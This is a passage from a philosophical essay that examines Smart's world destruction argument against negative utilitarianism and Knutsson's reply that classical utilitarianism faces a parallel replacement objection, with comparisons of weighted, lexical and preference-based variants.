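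The addendum dates from 1962, four years after Smart's paper. Critical Rationalism's *Facts, Standards and Truth* (2013), a summary of the addendum, does not mention Smart, but it makes Ord's point about the criterion plausible. Popper argues in the addendum that we can search for truth without having a criterion of truth, and that ethics, like science, has no authorities. We learn about moral standards partly by trial and error, and should be prepared to reconsider them when we meet objections. Someone who thinks about ethics this way can recommend "Minimize suffering" as an improvement on "Maximize happiness" without committing to do whatever it implies.

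Ord's remark about rules of thumb is harder to accept. The Center for Reducing Suffering objects that Popper called his three principles the most important ones of "humanitarian and equalitarian ethics", a strange description of practical tips for governments. It also quotes his statement that the fight against suffering "must be considered a duty", and finds no sign that he exempted individuals from it. The Center seems right on this point. But Popper could believe that we all have a duty to relieve suffering without believing that we may do it by killing the people who suffer.

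## Does classical utilitarianism escape the same objection?

Smart's objection applies to negative utilitarianism whether or not Popper held that view. Smart also claimed that classical utilitarianism "does better in these matters". It does in the case he describes, as the example of the 1,000 people showed. But Knutsson argues that if we change the case a little, a classical utilitarian must kill everyone too.

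### The argument before and after Smart

Hedenius, who published the argument in Swedish three years before Smart, tested a milder theory than the one Smart attacked. Under that theory, happiness might make up for a toothache. But if the world contains evils that no good can counterbalance, such as prolonged torture, a ruler who accepts the theory has the same reason to end the world.

Later writers repeated Smart's version. Toby Ord used it in *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian* (2013), an open note to friends in the effective altruism movement. Some of them had begun to call themselves negative utilitarians, and he wanted to change their minds. Like Smart, he thinks most of us want humanity to continue because we see some positive value in it.

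Ord describes himself as very sympathetic to utilitarianism, which Knutsson considers typical of philosophers who use the world destruction argument. They often favour classical utilitarianism or something close to it, and they treat the argument as a reason for their choice. Knutsson asks whether the argument supports that choice.

### Killing everyone and replacing them

Knutsson collects five cases from earlier writers. Two count against negative utilitarianism: Smart's own, and the paradise that still contains some mild suffering. The other three count against classical utilitarianism:

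- If life continues, the future will contain more suffering than happiness. Someone can painlessly kill everyone.
- Someone can kill everyone on Earth and put new beings in their place, and the future will then contain more well-being, perhaps only slightly more.
- The world is already a paradise without any suffering, but someone can kill its inhabitants and replace them with beings who have still more well-being in total.

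The cases with new beings develop the replacement argument. Dale Jamieson wrote in 1984 that many philosophers had rejected total utilitarianism partly because of this argument. As he described it, a utilitarian cannot object to painlessly killing everyone now alive if equally happy people, who would not otherwise have lived, take their place. Equal happiness makes the killing only permissible, but it becomes a duty in Knutsson's cases because the new beings are better off than those they replace.

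Suppose the ruler can replace the 1,000 people, who each have 100 units of happiness and 10 of suffering ahead, with 1,000 others who would each have 110 and 10. This would raise the net total from 90,000 to 100,000, so a classical utilitarian must tell him to do it. The victims would lose their happiness, as Smart said, but a classical utilitarian adds up well-being regardless of whose it is, and the newcomers would more than make up the loss. The replacements could be genetically modified animals, brains in vats or sentient machines, and they need not live on Earth.

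The replacement argument works only if there is no room for both groups, or if the old group would somehow get in the way. Otherwise the ruler could create the new people and spare the old ones, the total would be 190,000, and killing anyone would be wrong. This condition makes the case more contrived, though hardly more so than Smart's weapon.

### Must a classical world-exploder be a pessimist?

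In 1989, J. J. C. Smart thought that a classical utilitarian could be a benevolent world-exploder only if they were a pessimist who believed, like Schopenhauer, that sentient beings are inevitably, or at least for the most part, more miserable than happy. Knutsson replies that nothing close to Schopenhauer's pessimism is necessary, and that the beings now alive need not be more miserable than happy.

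The replacement cases show this, since everyone in them may be very happy. But J. J. C. Smart could answer that a world-exploder leaves nobody behind, so a classical utilitarian would explode the world only if he expected more suffering than happiness. This is true, but he could expect that without thinking that most lives are miserable. Suppose 900 people each have 10 units more happiness than suffering ahead, and another 100 each have 100 units more suffering than happiness. The total is minus 1,000. If the only choice is between killing everyone and doing nothing, a classical utilitarian must kill everyone, even though nine people in ten have good lives.

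The total may look even worse if we count animals. Knutsson cites two experts who rated the lives of American farm animals on a scale from −10 to 10. The agricultural economist F. Bailey Norwood gave caged laying hens −8, and the animal welfare specialist Sara Shields gave them −7. They differed by 11 points on chickens raised for meat, which Norwood rated 3 and Shields rated −8. Knutsson describes the ratings as judgment calls. He adds that many wild animals have numerous offspring, most of which die young.

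A classical utilitarian who accepts the grimmer estimates can still answer that closing the farms would be better than destroying the world, because it would end the hens' misery and keep the human happiness. A strict negative utilitarian cannot prefer this reform to a weapon that ends all suffering. Wild animals are a harder problem for the classical utilitarian, because nobody knows how to make their lives good on a large scale.

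### Is the killing less objectionable?

Knutsson compares three lines of defence that either kind of utilitarian might use, and finds that none of them favours the classical side. The first is that the killing would not be so bad. A classical utilitarian might say, for instance, that he would kill everyone in fewer situations than a negative utilitarian would. Knutsson answers that "fewer" means little without a way to count possible situations. There are also situations in which only the classical utilitarian would kill. If the replacements would each have 200 units of happiness and 20 of suffering, the net total would double to 180,000, but the suffering would double too. A negative utilitarian choosing only between replacing people and leaving them alone would therefore leave them alone.

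Knutsson is right about replacement, but in Smart's kind of case the classical utilitarian can make his point without counting. Suppose the only options are to end all life or to let it continue. A classical utilitarian would end it only if the future held more suffering than happiness. Any such future contains some suffering, so a negative utilitarian would end it too. But a negative utilitarian would also end life when the future held some suffering and more happiness. So classical utilitarianism does better in every choice of this kind in which we think the killing wrong and the future contains more happiness than suffering.

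Knutsson thinks a negative utilitarian's best reply is that killing to prevent something worse is among the least objectionable kinds of killing. His examples are putting down an injured animal, a police officer shooting someone who is about to kill, and killing in war to prevent more violence. Killing people to make room for happier ones seems much worse to him. The contrast has some force, but Smart's victims differ from those in the examples because most of them want to live and they threaten nobody. The comparison is weakest in the paradise, where the killing may prevent only one headache.

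Either side can also try to change how we feel about the outcome. The classical utilitarian Torbjörn Tännsjö has asked why we should not step down in favour of wiser and more peaceful beings who would enjoy life more. Knutsson notes that Tännsjö may have had a gradual and peaceful replacement in mind, which is much easier to accept, since every generation gives way to another. A negative utilitarian can describe the torture that future people will suffer if humanity survives, and ask why we should not step down to spare them.

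Knutsson goes further and denies that positive well-being exists. He says that when he examines his experiences, even at moments of great success, he finds relief or excitement but nothing above neutral. He admits that people who disagree with him may simply be classifying experiences differently, and that he does not know what more to say to them. If he were right, there would be no happiness to promote, so a classical utilitarian would have to minimize suffering just as a negative utilitarian does, and would also have to use Smart's weapon.

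### Would it ever be the best thing to do?

The second line of defence is that killing everyone is very unlikely to be best in real life. Both kinds of utilitarian can achieve more by compromising with people who have other values than by making enemies of them, and a failed attempt might leave the world worse by either standard. Knutsson suspects that the two theories are about equally likely to recommend the killing someday. He does not try to prove this, but he says that anyone who thinks negative utilitarianism is worse here has to explain why. One explanation is that a classical utilitarian would usually have to create a happier population as well as destroy the old one. Knutsson doubts that this makes the killing less likely to be best, but the question depends on guesses about technology in the distant future.

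Practical replies do not answer Smart, who stipulates that the weapon works. Tabatabaei (2026), in *From The Decrease of Suffering to The Destruction of The World*, makes this complaint about several defenders of negative utilitarianism, including David Pearce, who argues that nobody could plan the extinction of all life without causing distress. Tabatabaei also worries that people who set out to reduce suffering may slide by small steps into eliminating those who suffer. One of his examples is Jonestown, the settlement in Guyana where members of an American religious movement died in 1978. But its leader, Jim Jones, told his followers that they were building a socialist paradise, which is closer to the Utopian politics Popper was attacking than to "Minimize suffering".

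The third line of defence is that a good utilitarian would not calculate in such cases. R. M. Hare and others argued that we usually get the best results by acquiring firm moral habits, including a horror of killing, rather than calculating consequences each time. Knutsson objects that this concerns how we should make decisions, not what makes an act right. The killing could still be right even if no decent person would do it. He also thinks that if killing everyone really were best, it would probably be best for somebody, such as a president, to be prepared to do it. A negative utilitarian can recommend these habits too, because other people would distrust someone who was open to killing everyone, and their distrust would make it harder for him to relieve suffering as well as to promote happiness.

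### Animals and renewed evolution

R. N. Smart's own factual premise is open to doubt, because his weapon spares the animals. Our disappearance would eventually end factory farming, but it would also remove the only species that might one day help wild animals suffering from hunger, disease and injury. *Negative Utilitarianism* suggests that the ruler could be the saviour of the animals, but he could save them only by killing them too. The name "world-exploder" suggests that Smart had this in mind by the end of the paper, although the weapon he described at the start spares animals.

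John Watkins objected in 1963 that even a weapon that killed every sentient creature might not minimize pain, because living matter might emerge again from the slime and evolution start over, perhaps with more pain than before. To minimize pain, one would have to destroy the possibility of life, which he liked to think was beyond human power. According to Tabatabaei, J. J. C. Smart answered in 1989 that hundreds of millions of years without suffering would still be a gain.

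Whether it would be a gain depends on what came afterwards. Suppose life on Earth could last another 500 million years, with 10 units of suffering every million years, or 5,000 in all. If the ruler causes a gap of 200 million years and life then returns much as before, there will be only 3,000 units. If the new creatures suffer twice as much as the old ones, there will be 6,000, and he will have made things worse. A negative utilitarian cares about the total suffering, so a long peaceful interval matters only if it lowers that total.

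Knutsson adds that surviving humans might spread suffering to other planets or reduce it there, and that a later civilization on Earth might do either. A negative utilitarian could therefore reasonably refuse to use a weapon that killed only humans, or even one that killed all animals too, because she could not tell whether it would reduce suffering in the long run. Smart would need the more fanciful weapon described earlier, which also stops sentient life from evolving again.

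H. B. Acton, Watkins's partner in the 1963 symposium, argued instead that R. N. Smart had confused reducing suffering to the least possible amount with eliminating it. J. J. C. Smart replied that this was like saying that zero is not a number. He was right about the strict theory, because if the ruler can bring suffering down to zero, zero is the least possible amount.

### Which milder forms escape?

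Fricke distinguishes giving suffering relative priority, which is the weighted form, from giving it absolute priority. Absolute views can differ on what we should do about happiness once we have minimized suffering. We might have a duty to maximize happiness (the lexical form), promoting it might be praiseworthy but optional, or it might not matter at all. These differences do not affect Smart's ruler, who never gets as far as considering happiness.

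The table applies the main views to the 1,000 people, who each have 100 units of happiness and 10 of suffering. In every column the ruler has only two options, and the killing is painless.

| View | Destroy everyone or leave them alone? | Replace them with 1,000 people who have 110 and 10 each? | Replace them with 1,000 people who have 200 and 20 each? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | Leave alone | Replace | Replace |
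| Strict negative | Destroy | Either | Leave alone |
| Lexical negative | Destroy | Replace | Leave alone |
| Weighted, suffering counts 5 times | Leave alone | Replace | Replace |
| Weighted, suffering counts 12 times | Destroy | Replace | Leave alone |

If the weight on suffering is low enough to escape Smart's objection (below ten, as before), the weighted form still faces the replacement argument, as classical utilitarianism does. The lexical form faces both Smart's objection and the replacement argument. Because it breaks ties by happiness, it requires the ruler to replace people with happier ones when the suffering is equal.

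The weighted form also has a problem with its scale. Fricke thinks we can compare happiness with suffering only by asking which combinations people would prefer. If someone would gladly accept a certain pain for a certain pleasure, it is hard to see why the pleasure should have to be five times greater. Ord makes the same point with an example in which everyone wants to accept 5 units of suffering in return for 10 of happiness, and nobody else is affected. A weighted negative utilitarian who counts suffering more than twice as heavily as happiness must forbid the exchange, although each person would be better off.

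On a view closer to Hedenius's, happiness can outweigh mild suffering, but no amount of it can outweigh suffering beyond some threshold. The ruler should then spare a world of toothaches but might have to destroy one that contains torture. Ord objects that we can get from agony to a pinprick by a series of barely noticeable steps. If no step makes an infinite difference, agony is only finitely worse than a pinprick, and enough happiness could outweigh it. A defender has to say where the infinite difference comes in, or deny that there must be a sharp boundary.

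Fricke's own proposals change what we count. In one version, we subtract each person's suffering from that person's happiness and minimize only the suffering that is left over. The 1,000 people have none left over, so the ruler has no duty to kill them. But if one more person had a life of torment, and the ruler could ease it only by killing the 1,000, he would have to kill them all, however happy they were. Fricke does not find this absurd, but he doubts that many people would accept it.

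He has more hope for a version based on preferences, in which we minimize the unfulfilled preferences that we could have fulfilled by acting differently. The people in Smart's example want to go on living, and the ruler would leave that preference unfulfilled by killing them when he could let them live. Creating new people with satisfied preferences would not make up for this, because this view does not count satisfied preferences as a further good. So this version seems to avoid both Smart's objection and the replacement argument. However, it again allows us to make one person suffer for the greater benefit of others, which Popper wanted to rule out. In *Exit Duty Generator*, Häyry (2023) also gives up the usual focus on pleasure and pain, and bases negative utilitarianism on needs to avoid a duty to end all sentient life.

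### What a classical utilitarian can still answer

A classical utilitarian could avoid the replacement argument by refusing to count the happiness of people who do not yet exist. Killing the 1,000 would then lose 90,000 units and gain nothing. Ord mentions views of this kind but rejects them. Someone who ignores future people altogether has no reason to leave them a habitable planet. A compromise is to count only the amount by which a new life exceeds some critical level. If the level is 50, replacements with a net 100 units each would add 50,000, too little to justify the killing. But replacements with 150 each would add 100,000, and the ruler would still have to kill the 1,000. With either change, the theory is no longer the classical one that Smart recommended.

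The classical utilitarian could instead accept that he has no advantage over the negative utilitarian when it comes to killing, and object to her view on other grounds. Ord describes a utopia without suffering that is about to lose almost all its joy, leaving its people only muzak and potatoes to look forward to. Nobody dies or suffers, so a strict negative utilitarian does not care whether this happens. Knutsson's comparison does not cover this objection, although his claim that there is no positive well-being would answer it.

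Gustafsson (2022), in *Against negative utilitarianism*, concedes that many of the familiar counterexamples have counterparts that apply to classical utilitarianism, so they do little to decide between the theories. He offers a new counterexample with two possible outcomes. In one, everyone has a century of bliss followed by a pinprick. In the other, one person has a century of torture and everyone else feels neither pleasure nor pain. If there are enough people, the pinpricks add up to more suffering than the torture, so a negative utilitarian who simply adds up pain must choose the torture. Gustafsson believes that classical utilitarianism faces no similar counterexample.

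The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to Gustafsson's "Against Negative Utilitarianism"* describes a case that raises a similar objection to classical utilitarianism. In the first outcome, everyone has a neutral century. In the second, one person is tortured for a century, while everyone else has fifty years of torture, fifty years of equally intense pleasure, and one tiny extra pleasure. With enough people, the tiny pleasures outweigh the first person's torture, so a classical utilitarian must choose the second outcome. The utilitarian can reply that the others lose nothing if their pleasure really matches their torture, but many people would not believe that it does. The Center cites an informal survey of 99 people in which about 45 per cent would refuse even one minute of intense suffering for any number of extra happy years.

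Someone who is not a utilitarian can reject both theories. Tabatabaei points out that Knutsson's reply works only against rival utilitarians and does not defend negative utilitarianism itself. Knutsson doesn't claim that it does, since he aims only to compare the two. A philosopher who thinks that people have a right not to be killed can condemn both Smart's ruler and the ruler who replaces his subjects on that ground, without measuring anyone's happiness. She may still wonder why the end of humanity would be bad apart from the killing. Roberts (2025), in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition?*, argues that Jeff McMahan's recent explanation leaves out a critical step.
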